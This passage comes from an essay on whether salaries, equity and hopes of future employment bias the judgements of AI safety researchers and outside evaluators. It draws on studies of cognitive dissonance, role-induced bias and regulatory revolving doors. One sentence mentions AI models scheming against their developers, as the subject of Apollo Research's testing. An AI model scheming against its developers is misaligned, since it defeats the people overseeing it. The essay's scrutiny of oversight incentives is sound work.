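| Joined a lab | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Joined a nonprofit | 30% | 35% | 35% |

A careful analyst who compared people with the same starting answer would conclude that the two kinds of job had pushed researchers' answers ten points apart, even though neither job had any effect. The error comes from matching people on their first answers.

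Researchers could reduce the problem by surveying people several times before anyone changes jobs, since an average of five answers is closer to someone's typical view than a single answer. A better method would be to study cases where luck partly decided who got a lab job. People who narrowly got an offer and people who narrowly missed one should have similar views beforehand, including views the survey doesn't measure.

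Selection can also have the opposite effect. Festinger and Carlsmith criticised an earlier experiment by Herbert Kelman, in which more people agreed to argue against their own opinions when the reward was larger. Those who complied for a large reward presumably included more people with strong objections than those who complied for a small one, so the two groups weren't comparable. Similarly, a lab that doubles its pay may start to attract researchers who were previously too worried to join. Its staff would then become more worried on average, and anyone looking only at the averages might conclude that high pay makes people more alert to danger.

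### Workers who come to believe that a dangerous job is safe

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens applied dissonance theory to dangerous work in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*. According to a short account by FEE, an American free-market foundation, higher wages attract workers to a hazardous job, and the workers then convince themselves that it isn't hazardous. Because they believe this, they don't buy safety equipment when they can.

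In their model, Akerlof and Dickens assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, since it is unpleasant to think of oneself as being in danger. They also assumed that people have some control over their beliefs, for example through the information they pay attention to, and that a belief tends to last once adopted. A comforting belief can therefore harm workers who adopt it early on, when they can't do anything about the danger, and still hold it later, when they could protect themselves. Akerlof and Dickens assumed that people are more likely to deceive themselves when doing so has little downside. They didn't think that workers literally decide to be irrational, though Econlib, an economics website, describes the people in the model as fully rational agents who deliberately choose to be.

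In a simplified example, a worker faces a 10% risk of an accident. Fear reduces their well-being by 50 units multiplied by the risk they believe they face, so they lose 5 units if they know the true risk. If they convince themselves that the risk is zero, they lose nothing to fear, but they also skip some precautions. If skipping precautions reduces their well-being by 3 units on average, denial leaves them 2 units better off. If it reduces their well-being by 8 units instead, denial leaves them 3 units worse off.

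A worker can also partly deny the risk, believing it is lower than it really is but not zero. Suppose that an accident costs 100 units and that precautions would prevent it. If the precautions cost 7 units, skipping them saves 7 but adds an expected loss of 10, which gives the net loss of 3 above. If they cost 2, skipping them gives the net loss of 8. A worker who thinks the precautions are worth the price will buy them, so the believed risk can fall to 7% in the first case and 2% in the second before the worker stops buying them.

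| What the worker believes | Total cost if precautions are expensive (7 units) | Total cost if precautions are cheap (2 units) |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, 10% | 5 | 5 |
| The lowest risk at which they still take precautions | 3.5 (at 7%) | 1 (at 2%) |
| No risk at all | 3 | 8 |

The totals include fear and the net loss from skipping precautions, but not the price of the precautions. When precautions are expensive, the worker is still best off in complete denial. When they are cheap, the worker does best by believing the risk is 2%, which is enough to make them take precautions but causes little fear. Similarly, in Dickens's crime model, people distort their beliefs only as much as they need to feel comfortable.

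A safety researcher could end up in this middle position. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of catastrophe may run the same tests as someone who thinks it is 10%, so neither would learn from their daily work that their estimate was wrong. The difference matters only in decisions such as whether to delay a release that would be acceptable at 2% but not at 10%.

In the model, the wage draws people into the dangerous job, but once they are there, their beliefs depend on how unpleasant the fear is and how much they would lose by being wrong. A pay rise that affected neither would not change their beliefs. So the model, like the 1959 experiment, gives little support to the idea that a big salary by itself makes people complacent. Equity differs from salary because its value can depend on the company's safety decisions.

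Studies of real workers suggest that denial is far from complete. The economist Kip Viscusi estimates that American workers receive about $245 billion a year (in 2004 dollars) in extra pay for risking injury, or 5% of all wages. They could hardly bargain for this extra pay if they thought their jobs were safe. In *Job Safety*, he also reports a survey of 496 workers in which everyone in the most hazardous industries called their job dangerous.

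These findings count against the most extreme version of the model, in which workers end up believing there is no risk at all. They don't rule out the middle position, since a worker can call a job dangerous and still think it half as dangerous as it is. The extra pay is also weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because Akerlof and Dickens assume that workers know about the danger when they accept the job and deceive themselves later. The best test would follow the same workers from their first day and compare the risk they perceive with the actual accident rate. Like Viscusi's workers, several lab staff acknowledge the danger of their work. They say openly that AI could kill everyone, but this doesn't show that they have judged the size of the risk correctly.

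### When other people bear the cost

The risk of getting hurt keeps factory workers from misjudging danger too badly. This risk constrains AI researchers much less, because one researcher's mistake mostly affects other people.

Suppose that a lab researcher, like the worker, would avoid 5 units of fear by deciding that a new model is safe. They then skip a test, which causes 8,000 units of expected harm worldwide, of which the researcher bears 1. Denial leaves the researcher 4 units better off and everyone else 7,999 units worse off. A factory worker who expected to bear all 8,000 units themselves would never take that risk.

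Most safety researchers care about other people, and many took up the work for that reason. Even if a researcher gives other people's losses only one thousandth of the weight of their own, their total loss from the mistake is about 9 units, and they no longer gain from denial.

But this works only if the researcher considers those losses while the belief is forming. Akerlof and Dickens assumed that people foresee the consequences of self-deception. Dickens found that if the reaction in his crime model were unconscious and short-sighted, people could deceive themselves in a wider range of situations. An altruistic researcher may care a great deal about the 8,000 units and still never weigh them against the comfort of feeling safe.

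Researchers may also expect colleagues to catch their mistakes. If there is a 99% chance that a colleague will run the missing test, the expected harm falls from 8,000 units to 80. The researcher's own share of that, plus a thousandth of everyone else's, comes to about 0.09 units, far less than the 5 units of fear that denial spares the researcher. Each person's reasoning may be sound as long as the others are careful, but if they all rely on one another this way, nobody runs the test.

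Factory workers also get frequent reminders of the danger. Even someone who has convinced themselves that a machine is safe may change their mind when it injures a colleague. AI researchers can learn from seeing models misbehave, but a good record with small failures is weak evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened. A researcher who puts its probability at 2% when it is really 10% could work for years without seeing anything that proves them wrong.

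## Whether a financial stake changes what people believe

Safety researchers who own shares in their lab have a reason to hope that its next model doesn't need to be delayed, because a delay could lower the value of their shares, though not their salary. Surveys of shareholders can't show whether this hope affects their beliefs, because people who are already optimistic are more likely to buy shares. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning stakes at random, so that people with different stakes start with the same views on average.

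### Taking sides in a lawsuit

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of students tried to settle a lawsuit. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. They knew that a judge had read those pages too and had decided what the motorcyclist should get. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied, but they weren't told the amount before bargaining.

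The students played for small amounts of real money, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1, according to Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and could earn a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of it, so both sides had a reason to guess accurately.

Some students learned which side they were on before they read the testimony. Their guesses differed by $18,555 on average, with the motorcyclists expecting the larger award, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. Other students learned their side only after reading the testimony and guessing. Their guesses differed by $6,936, and 6% of the pairs failed to settle. These students didn't know their side when they guessed, so their gap can only be due to chance. Knowing one's side while reading therefore added roughly $11,600 to the gap, more than a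 third of what the judge awarded.

Both groups knew their side by the time they negotiated, so the bias seems to have arisen while they were reading. Autor's notes suggest that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. If so, researchers who studied AI risk for years before a lab offered them a job, as Joe Carlsmith did, should be less prone to this bias than those who learn the subject at a lab, as many young recruits do.

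In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried to remove the bias. They gave the same case to 98 MBA students, whose results counted towards their grade in a negotiation class. All of them knew their side from the start. Before guessing, about half had to write down the weaknesses in their own case.

| | Gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
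|---|---|---|
| No list (26 pairs) | $21,783 | 35% |
| Listed weaknesses in their own case (23 pairs) | $4,676 | 4% |

Listing weaknesses removed most of the gap, but warning people about the bias had no effect in the team's earlier research. Students who were warned expected their opponents to be biased and seemed to think they were immune themselves. Lab employees who read about motivated reasoning might similarly become more suspicious of their critics without examining their own views.

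These effects may be smaller than first reported. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often, as in the original, but the difference was much smaller, and one of the statistical analyses favoured the conclusion of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success, because the effect was in the same direction and students' biased weighing of the arguments accounted for the lower settlement rate.

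Professional negotiators seem to have the same bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked each side which other districts were a fair comparison for setting teachers' pay, and each side tended to choose districts that supported its own position. This was not an experiment, and Autor notes that the negotiators may have answered tactically. But the finding resembles Zarkesh's worry about Anthropic, because a lab looks more responsible if its staff compare it with the most reckless competitor they can think of.

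### Bias without a financial stake

The students in the lawsuit had both a role and a financial stake, so either could have caused the bias. Engel and Glöckner (2012) separated the two in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*. They asked 149 students in Bonn to imagine they were interns for either the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. The students read the evidence and spent 20 minutes outlining an argument for their side. Their work as interns then ended, and they predicted how a real court had decided the case. The only money that depended on their answer was a €5 bonus for getting it right.

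The students who had worked for the prosecution predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often than those who had worked for the defence, and thought it 16 points more likely that the defendant was guilty. They had nothing to gain from favouring their old side, and a biased answer could cost them €5, so they probably believed what they said. Engel and Glöckner traced the bias mainly to students playing down the evidence against their side. The bias persisted in a second experiment with a larger bonus.

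Evidence from real lawyers is less clear because they partly choose whom they represent, the same selection problem as before, which Spamann (2024) points out in a review of earlier research. He randomly assigned law students to a side and found a substantial bias after 40 minutes or less. A simple attempt to correct it failed. He also cites a study of law students in a moot court competition, who had typically spent more than 30 hours on their case over several weeks and were still biased despite knowing the other side's arguments.

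Experienced debaters also come to believe their own arguments. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports experiments at international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly decide which side each team must defend. Debaters assigned to opposite sides came to disagree about facts relevant to the motion, and grew more confident in the position they had to defend. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after debaters had heard the other side's arguments for about an hour, and even when debaters were offered ten times as much money for accurate answers.

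Debating, like lab work, attracts clever people who know how to argue, but debaters accept a new side every round and their careers don't depend on any of them. It is unclear how long their new beliefs last. Engel and Glöckner mention earlier work in which similar distortions of the evidence faded after some time. A lab researcher who defends the company's plans every week would have less time to recover, though nobody has tested whether the effect builds up.

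These experiments suggest that a researcher's duties could matter as much as their equity. Some safety staff write the case for releasing a model, while others look for its faults. If arguing for a position makes people believe it, the second group should become more worried about the model, even if both groups hold the same equity. The results also fit the small shift among students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees in the 2024 dissonance replication.

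Bias from one duty may persist when a person moves to another. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who persuades a client to keep her firm by arguing that she can help the client succeed. When she later has to report on whether the client is likely to survive, the reasons for optimism come to mind more easily. A safety researcher who defends a model to regulators and later evaluates its successor could have the same difficulty.

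Roles may also affect people's values more than their forecasts. Engel and Glöckner describe an earlier version of the lawsuit experiment, from 1993, in which students' roles changed their opinion of a fair settlement more than their prediction of the judge's award. Unlike a view of fairness, a prediction can be proved wrong. If this carries over to labs, a survey limited to the probability of catastrophe might show little change among staff who have become much more willing to take that risk.

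### Giving people shares

*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018) reports one of the few large experiments that gave people financial assets and then measured their political views. About six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo randomly assigned 1,036 Jewish Israeli voters to be offered assets and 309 to a control group. The assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian share prices, and some people received vouchers to invest instead. Each holding was initially worth about $50 or $100. For up to seven weeks, participants could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holding each week, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision.

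Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate, anonymous surveys so that participants wouldn't guess what the experiment was for. This worked, since only one of the 840 people who accepted the assets mentioned the elections when asked what researchers might learn from the study.

In the control group, 36% voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace negotiations, and 25% voted for left-wing parties, which supported them. The assets lowered the right's share by 4 to 5 percentage points and raised the left's by 4 to 6. Other researchers had found an effect about as large from living within range of rockets from Gaza. The effect of the assets on voting intentions was still there a year later.

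This is weaker evidence than it first appears that shareholders believe what suits their shares. Progress towards peace tends to raise both Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so people with shares had a financial reason to vote for it. But about a third of the treatment group had to give up their assets the weekend before the election. Their votes could no longer affect the value of their holdings, yet the effect on them was at least as strong. People given $50 also changed their votes almost as much as people given $100. Jha and Shayo therefore reject the idea that people were voting to protect their investments.

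The researchers think the assets taught participants to see the conflict differently. Participants began to follow the financial news, learned more about the stock market and predicted a better economy after a peace agreement. They became more willing to accept specific concessions for peace, but they didn't become more left-wing in general, since their views on economic policy, if anything, moved slightly to the right.

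Lab equity could work similarly. An employee who follows the share price will learn a lot about competitors, customers and regulation, and may come to see AI policy as an investor would. This could make them more favourable to the company, but also more cautious, since a serious accident or scandal would hurt the shares, just as conflict hurts Israel's economy. However, the assets in the experiment tracked whole markets or a few large banks and telecoms companies, while a lab employee's wealth can depend on a single firm whose decisions they help to make.

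The experiment also suggests that people's views may not change back once they sell their shares, because ownership can change what they know and pay attention to. A former employee who sold all their shares and still defends the lab may have learned something true or may still think like an investor.

### Owners who overreact to news

Owning something can make people more optimistic about it after good news and more pessimistic after bad news. Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas found this in *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (2021), in experiments where people owned some goods and not others, and received information about the quality of both. Participants' estimates for goods they didn't own were close to what probability theory prescribes, but they put too much weight on the latest news about their own. Hartzmark and colleagues found that this happened because people pay more attention to what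 they own.

Suppose good news should raise an estimate from 50% to 60%, and bad news should lower it to 40%. An owner might overreact to either, moving to 68% or 32% instead. If both kinds of news are equally likely, the owner's estimate still averages 50%.

Such an owner would pass the earlier test, because their views move in both directions, but would still misjudge the risk after every piece of news. A survey would have to measure how far researchers' views move as well as in which direction, for instance by showing the same test results to lab staff and to equally expert outsiders.

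An owner who overreacts to news would become too optimistic after years of good news. Anthropic's staff have had plenty of good news about the value of their shares. But they could be far too confident about Anthropic's revenue and still judge the danger of its models correctly, because news about a company's value isn't news about AI safety. An alarming safety result might even affect shareholders more than other people, because shareholders follow the company more closely.

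### Employees who bet on their own company

Several companies have run internal prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a product launching on time. The price of a contract shows roughly how likely the traders think the event is. If contracts on good news for the company usually cost more than they turn out to be worth, the traders are too optimistic.

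In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a large materials company they call Firm X. The markets' forecasts beat those of the companies' own experts, with an average squared error up to 25% lower. The most notable flaw was that Google's employees were too optimistic about Google. The errors generally shrank over time, partly because experienced and successful traders bet against them.

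Google's employees were in a position closer to that of AI lab staff than participants in a mock lawsuit are, because they were forecasting the results of their own work and many owned Google shares. They could also win prizes for accuracy. But their jobs and shares were not assigned at random, so optimistic people may have been more likely to join Google.

In an earlier paper on the Google markets, Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers found that the optimism was stronger after Google's share price had risen. We would expect this if the value of people's holdings affects their forecasts, but a rising share price can also put people in a good mood or give them real information about the company. The optimism was strongest among new employees. They would usually have held less stock than people who joined before Google went public, so this pattern fits fresh enthusiasm better than wealth.

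Employees who sat near one another also tended to trade alike. This may be the most relevant result for labs, because it suggests that optimism can spread between colleagues regardless of what shares they own. But these employees may also have traded alike because they worked on the same projects and heard the same news.

### When colleagues' denial makes the truth harder to face

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou developed a theory of how denial spreads. Like Akerlof and Dickens, he assumed that people can partly shield themselves from frightening news, but he added to the model colleagues whose mistakes can affect one another's prospects.

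A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A company receives bad news about its main project. An employee who accepts the news expects to lose 4 units, and dreading a loss hurts half as much as the loss itself, so they suffer 2 units of dread. Ignoring the news removes the dread but costs 5 units, because the employee will make worse decisions later. If colleagues also ignore the news, the company keeps pouring money into the project, and the employee's expected loss rises by up to 10 units:

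*dread = 0.5 × (4 + 10 × share of colleagues in denial)*

| Share of colleagues in denial | Dread if the employee can't avoid their mistakes | Dread if the employee can avoid them | Cost of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| All | 7 | 2 | 5 |

An employee is better off facing the truth when everyone else is realistic, but better off in denial when everyone else is in denial, because the truth has then become too unpleasant to face. The tipping point is 60%. Two companies with identical staff and identical news could therefore end up with nearly everyone accepting the problem at one and almost no one accepting it at the other.

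An employee who can escape the damage, perhaps because they can easily change jobs or have savings to cover the loss, has no such reason to join in. Their dread stays at 2 units however deluded their colleagues are, so they keep facing the truth. If colleagues' denial helps, for example by keeping them working hard on a disappointing project that is still worth finishing, the future looks less frightening as more of them deny the truth, and each employee has less reason to join them.

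Bénabou also found that realism and denial spread downwards from leaders. A chief executive's mistakes can ruin a junior employee, so it is much harder for the employee to admit that the boss is wrong than for the boss to admit that the employee is.

Bénabou wasn't writing about AI labs, so applying this model to lab equity is an inference. Employees with a lot of unvested stock lose money when their colleagues make mistakes, and they can't sell. Suppose a safety test goes badly and most of the staff convince themselves that it doesn't matter. A researcher who takes the result seriously must then expect the company to release the model anyway and an accident to destroy much of the value of their shares. If colleagues also took the result seriously, the researcher would expect only a short delay. The worse prospect makes the researcher more tempted to decide that the test was flawed.

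If this is right, employees who can sell their shares and invest elsewhere should find bad news about the company easier to accept. Researchers could test this using the staged release of Anthropic's shares, as long as they account for the possibility that worried employees sell first.

However, selling shares offers no protection from a global catastrophe. The labs' mistakes also endanger nonprofit researchers and everyone else, so under the model, outsiders have some reason to ignore the danger too. Equity adds a personal financial loss from accidents and scandals that would hurt one company but leave the rest of the world mostly unharmed.

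The effect of leaders is hard to predict. Anthropic warns of existential risks, so an employee who does the same isn't contradicting the company, and Bénabou's model would predict that employees are realistic about those risks. It would be harder for an employee to conclude that Anthropic shouldn't be racing at all, because the company's leaders have staked its future on the opposite view.

### Separating the effects of pay and equity

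Cognitive dissonance theory, known for the $1 and $20 experiment, predicts that beliefs will change most among people whose pay barely justified taking the job, while theories based on financial stakes predict the most change among people with the largest holdings. Comparing richer and poorer employees isn't enough to show which is right, because it doesn't separate what people expected to earn when they joined from what they could lose now.

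Salary and equity can vary independently. An early employee may have accepted a low salary and a few shares that later became very valuable, while a recent recruit may earn a very high salary with little equity.

| Pay expected on joining | Small holding now | Large holding now |
|---|---|---|
| Barely enough to accept the job | Dissonance predicts a large change, stakes a small one | Both predict a large change |
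| Far more than enough | Both predict a small change | Dissonance predicts a small change, stakes a large one |

Anthropic's earliest staff mostly belong in the top right corner, where the theories make the same prediction. So even if surveys found that their views had changed a great deal, we wouldn't know why. The useful comparison is between people in the top left corner, such as someone who left a well-paid trading job for a modest package at a lab, and those in the bottom right, such as a star recruit with a huge stock award.

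To test whether a financial stake changes people's beliefs, researchers would need to record the salary and equity each person expected on joining a lab, the least they would have accepted, and the current value of their vested and unvested shares. People tend to misremember the least they would have accepted, so it would be better to ask during recruitment or to estimate it from the offers they turned down. Researchers would also need to survey each person's views repeatedly, starting before the person joined.

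Comparing recruits who received their shares at different prices would also help. But share prices rise when AI improves, and news of those improvements could change anyone's views, so the comparison should be between colleagues who saw the same news at the same time but owned different numbers of shares. Later changes in share price can't alter what persuaded someone to join, so if those changes affect the person's views, dissonance about taking the job is an unlikely explanation. Dissonance would also be an unlikely explanation if a lab agreed to pay some evaluators in cash and their views then developed differently from those of similar colleagues with shares.

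The choice of questions also matters. A financial stake should mainly affect opinions on issues that could move the share price, such as whether to delay a release or support a strict new law. Dissonance should affect opinions on whatever troubled the person about taking the job, even if investors don't care about it. A questionnaire limited to the probability of extinction could miss both effects.

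Finding enough people would be difficult. Suppose that changes in researchers' risk estimates over two years have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A study with 25 people in each of the two useful groups would then have a good chance of detecting only differences of about 12 points or more. With 100 in each group, it could detect a difference of about six points. On the narrow count, the labs employed only about 90 technical safety researchers in 2025, so even a study that recruited all of them would miss a modest effect.

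## What revolving-door studies show about judging a future employer

Someone who owns no lab shares can still have a financial reason to please a lab, because it might hire them. This matters most for people who judge the labs from outside, such as staff at METR, government institutes, and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models would scheme against their developers. Economists have studied the same kind of situation in much larger occupations, where officials and analysts judge companies that later hire some of them. They call this movement of staff between an industry and the bodies that judge or regulate it the revolving door.

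### Favours or skill

According to the capture hypothesis, officials go easy on firms that might hire them. The skill-signalling hypothesis instead predicts that if firms want people who know the rules and apply them well, ambitious officials will work harder, and perhaps be tougher, to show their skill.

Kempf (2017), in *The Job Rating Game*, a study of credit analysts, sets out a simple model of the second hypothesis. People put more effort into their work until

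*cost of a little more effort = resulting rise in the chance of an offer × gain from taking the new job*

Say an AI evaluator could raise their chance of a lab offer by two percentage points by spending an extra month testing a model. The expected gain from that month is $1,000 if the lab job is worth $50,000 more to them than their present one, and $100,000 if it is worth $5 million more.

The same calculation applies to favours. If softening a report raised the chance of an offer by two percentage points, it too would be worth $100,000. A large pay gap therefore strengthens both incentives, and what the evaluator does depends on which behaviour the labs reward.

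### Patent examiners

The clearest evidence of capture comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all of these firms were law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a law firm may pay a new patent attorney up to $160,000. That raise is substantial but tiny compared with what a frontier lab can offer.

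Patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them, a relative increase of about 13% to 18%. The lower figure comes from comparing each examiner's decisions across firms and adjusting for differences in the quality of firms' applications, so generous examiners or excellent law firms can't explain it. Examiners also couldn't pick easy applications from a favourite firm, because the office assigns work within each specialist unit more or less at random.

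Two of Tabakovic and Wollmann's results count against the more innocent explanation that examiners admired certain firms' work, approved more of it for good reasons, and then applied to work there. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were worse than average. The leniency also averaged 16 points in years of strong private-sector hiring but 7.4 points in weak years, and an examiner's admiration for a firm shouldn't depend on the state of the economy.

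Examiners were also lenient towards firms that might have hired them but didn't. Those who took a job in a particular postcode had granted applications from other firms there at a rate about five percentage points higher. Examiners who later left for law firms also favoured firms near their old universities, where many people like to settle, but those who stayed at the patent office did not. Examiners had finished their studies before they saw any of the applications, so the quality of a firm's work can't have determined where they studied.

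A patent examiner can favor a future employer without making a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann think an examiner may just avoid annoying someone who could soon decide whether to hire them. Examination normally adds about 65 words to a patent's broadest claim, which narrows what the patent covers. When the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner, the examination added 12 to 14 fewer words.

The same examiners may have been good at the rest of their work. The patents they granted to applicants other than likely employers received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by colleagues who stayed. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to read much into this difference, but it fits with firms also wanting skilled examiners.

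### Government lawyers

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law on financial markets, often leave for firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. By the end of the study, 31% had moved to private law firms. Under the capture hypothesis, the cases handled by those who left should have ended more leniently for the defendants.

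SEC lawyers who later joined defence firms won higher damages than other SEC lawyers in cases involving damages, and their other results were similar. Those who joined firms specialising in SEC work were the toughest. deHaan and colleagues measured specialisation by how many of the study's cases each firm had defended. For each additional case a firm had defended, the lawyer who later joined it had won 28% more in damages while at the SEC. They were also about 7% more likely to have criminal proceedings run alongside their case and to charge the company's chief executive.

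The pattern makes sense if specialist firms value experience with SEC cases and lawyers work to acquire it. It is harder to explain if the best lawyers just win more and get better offers, because then those who joined other firms should also have been unusually tough, and they weren't.

The study is seriously limited because the SEC doesn't disclose which companies it investigated and decided not to charge. If a lawyer did a future employer the biggest favour, dropping a case, the data wouldn't show it. deHaan and colleagues tried to get round this by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop quietly. They found no sign that lawyers made up for being unable to drop these cases by being more lenient in them. This is reassuring, but it is only indirect evidence about the cases that never reached court.

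They also found some hints of capture. On a few measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington, where they were close to senior officials, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. In both groups, a lawyer's contacts may have been worth more to the firm than their record in court.

Federal prosecutors seem to behave differently from the SEC lawyers. Miller and Curry (2026) found that prosecutors who later went into private practice treated corporate defendants more leniently than those who stayed in government. The difference was clearest in cases involving big law firms, possibly because the prosecutors were negotiating with people who could hire them.

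### Credit analysts

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the companies they rate sometimes hire their analysts. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. They found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no evidence that these analysts inflated other firms' ratings. The effect was modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

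According to deHaan and colleagues, an earlier version of the study found that these analysts tended to be tough raters until their last year at the agency. If so, the inflation probably appeared only when a move was close, and wasn't a lasting trait of the people who moved.

Kempf studied 245 analysts at Moody's, one of the largest credit rating agencies, and 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. They rated securities built from bundles of loans, which later figured in the financial crisis. More than a quarter of the analysts left for prestigious investment banks that sold such securities. A separate team at Moody's corrects ratings after they are issued, so Kempf could measure accuracy by how much correction each analyst's ratings needed.

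She reports in a 2019 summary of the study that analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 5.5 percentage points more likely to join one of these banks, a 78% increase. General optimism about securities made no difference, but a bank was more likely to hire an analyst who had been optimistic about its own deals.

The link between accuracy and hiring could come from selection, since talented analysts were probably accurate before they thought of leaving. Kempf therefore looked for times when an analyst's chances of leaving rose for outside reasons. She used sudden increases in banks' demand for staff, and departures among colleagues who had started in the same year but rated different securities. In both cases, ratings became more accurate as the chance of a bank job rose, with a one-standard-deviation rise improving accuracy by 38% to 44%. So the prospect of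 leaving seems to have made analysts better at their current job, even though some also did favours for particular banks.

### Bank regulators

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that where and when enforcement was stricter, more US banking regulators left for the private sector, and even more people joined the regulatory agencies. If banks rewarded lenient regulators with jobs, fewer regulators should have left when enforcement was strict. The study used the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for the agencies, and measured strictness by the number of severe actions against banks, such as formal orders to stop a risky practice.

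Lucca and colleagues think "regulatory schooling" explains this better than favours do. People join a regulator to learn complicated rules, then take jobs at banks that need that knowledge. This is a form of skill-signalling, but it gives regulators who expect to make this move a reason to make the rules more complicated than necessary.

The test is limited, as they acknowledge, because it compares numbers of people, not individual decisions. A few regulators could have done favours for particular banks while their agencies as a whole were strict. Banks in trouble with a regulator may also be especially keen to hire its former staff, whatever those people did there.

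### Why the results differ

Kempf noticed that a study's findings depend on what it compares. Studies of how people treat the specific firm that later hires them tend to find favouritism, while studies of their work in general tend to find that the people who leave were better or tougher than those who stayed. Her own data contained both patterns, so they don't contradict each other.

It should therefore matter how many of a person's possible employers they judge. In any given period, about 7% of Kempf's analysts moved to an investment bank. They were almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they weren't rating (roughly 5.6%) as one whose products they were (roughly 1.4%). In a hypothetical example, leniency doubles an analyst's chance at the banks they rate, but also damages their reputation for accuracy and so cuts their chance everywhere else by 30%.

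| Likely employers | Chance of a job if accurate | Chance of a job if lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly banks the analyst doesn't rate | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Mostly banks the analyst rates | 7.0% | 12.2% |

In the first row, which resembles Kempf's data, honesty is slightly better for the analyst's career. The second row swaps the two chances, which makes leniency much better.

Who can see a favour also matters. Patent examiners and law firms know whom they are dealing with, because the patent office's letters prominently display the examiner's name and the firm's. The examiner's supervisor is supposed to review the decision but often does little more than sign it, so a firm can notice generous treatment that the examiner's managers miss. By contrast, an SEC lawyer who wins a large case in open court shows their skill to every law firm in the field, including ones they have never faced.

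The third condition is whether anyone can check the judgement later. A credit analyst who inflates a rating risks an embarrassing correction, and banks can use those corrections to identify the best analysts. Citations also reveal weak patents, but they take years to accumulate, and by then the examiner may have a new job. Regulators are the hardest to judge because, as Kempf points out, nobody knows how harsh a regulator ought to be. It is therefore difficult to tell whether a firm hired one for skill or for bias.

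These conditions fit most of the results, but economists worked them out after seeing those results, from a handful of occupations that also differ in other ways. The conditions are a reasonable guide to AI evaluation, although no one has tested them in that field.

### What officials did and what they believed

All of these studies measured conduct, so they can't show what the people studied believed. A patent examiner who approved a weak application may have known it was weak, or may have sincerely thought it was good because they hoped to work for the firm that filed it.

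US federal employees face restrictions on their later jobs once their salary passes a certain threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found that an unusual number of salaries sit just below it, especially at agencies with broad regulatory powers. This suggests that some officials deliberately forgo raises to keep their options open, though they could still judge companies honestly, or believe that they do.

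The mock interns in Engel and Glöckner's study probably believed their own biased predictions, and an examiner who spends months hoping for a job could believe their own biased judgments just as sincerely.

The patent office could test whether an examiner's bias is deliberate or sincere by asking examiners to predict privately, with a bonus for correct predictions, whether an independent colleague would grant the same application. An examiner who approves the application but predicts a rejection is knowingly doing a favour. If the examiner predicts approval and the colleague rejects it, the bias is more likely to be sincere.

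AI evaluators could take the same test. Imagine one who privately thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model will behave dangerously but, hoping for a job at the lab, signs a report that calls the risk low. An anonymous survey of their views would miss the problem because their belief hasn't changed. If their private estimate had also fallen to 5%, the survey would show a change, but readers of the report would be no better off.

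### Moves between labs, evaluators and governments

People have moved in both directions between the labs and the bodies that examine them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. So did Jade Leung of the UK AI Security Institute and Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at its US counterpart in 2024. The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late summer 2026, partly to show that independent checks on the labs are possible.

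Officials outside these institutes have moved as well. The Revolving Door Project (2026), an American campaign group, has counted more than 100 senior staff from the Biden administration who later joined companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. They came from the White House and many agencies, and most presumably never assessed an AI model. The count doesn't measure whether any of them had treated their future employers leniently.

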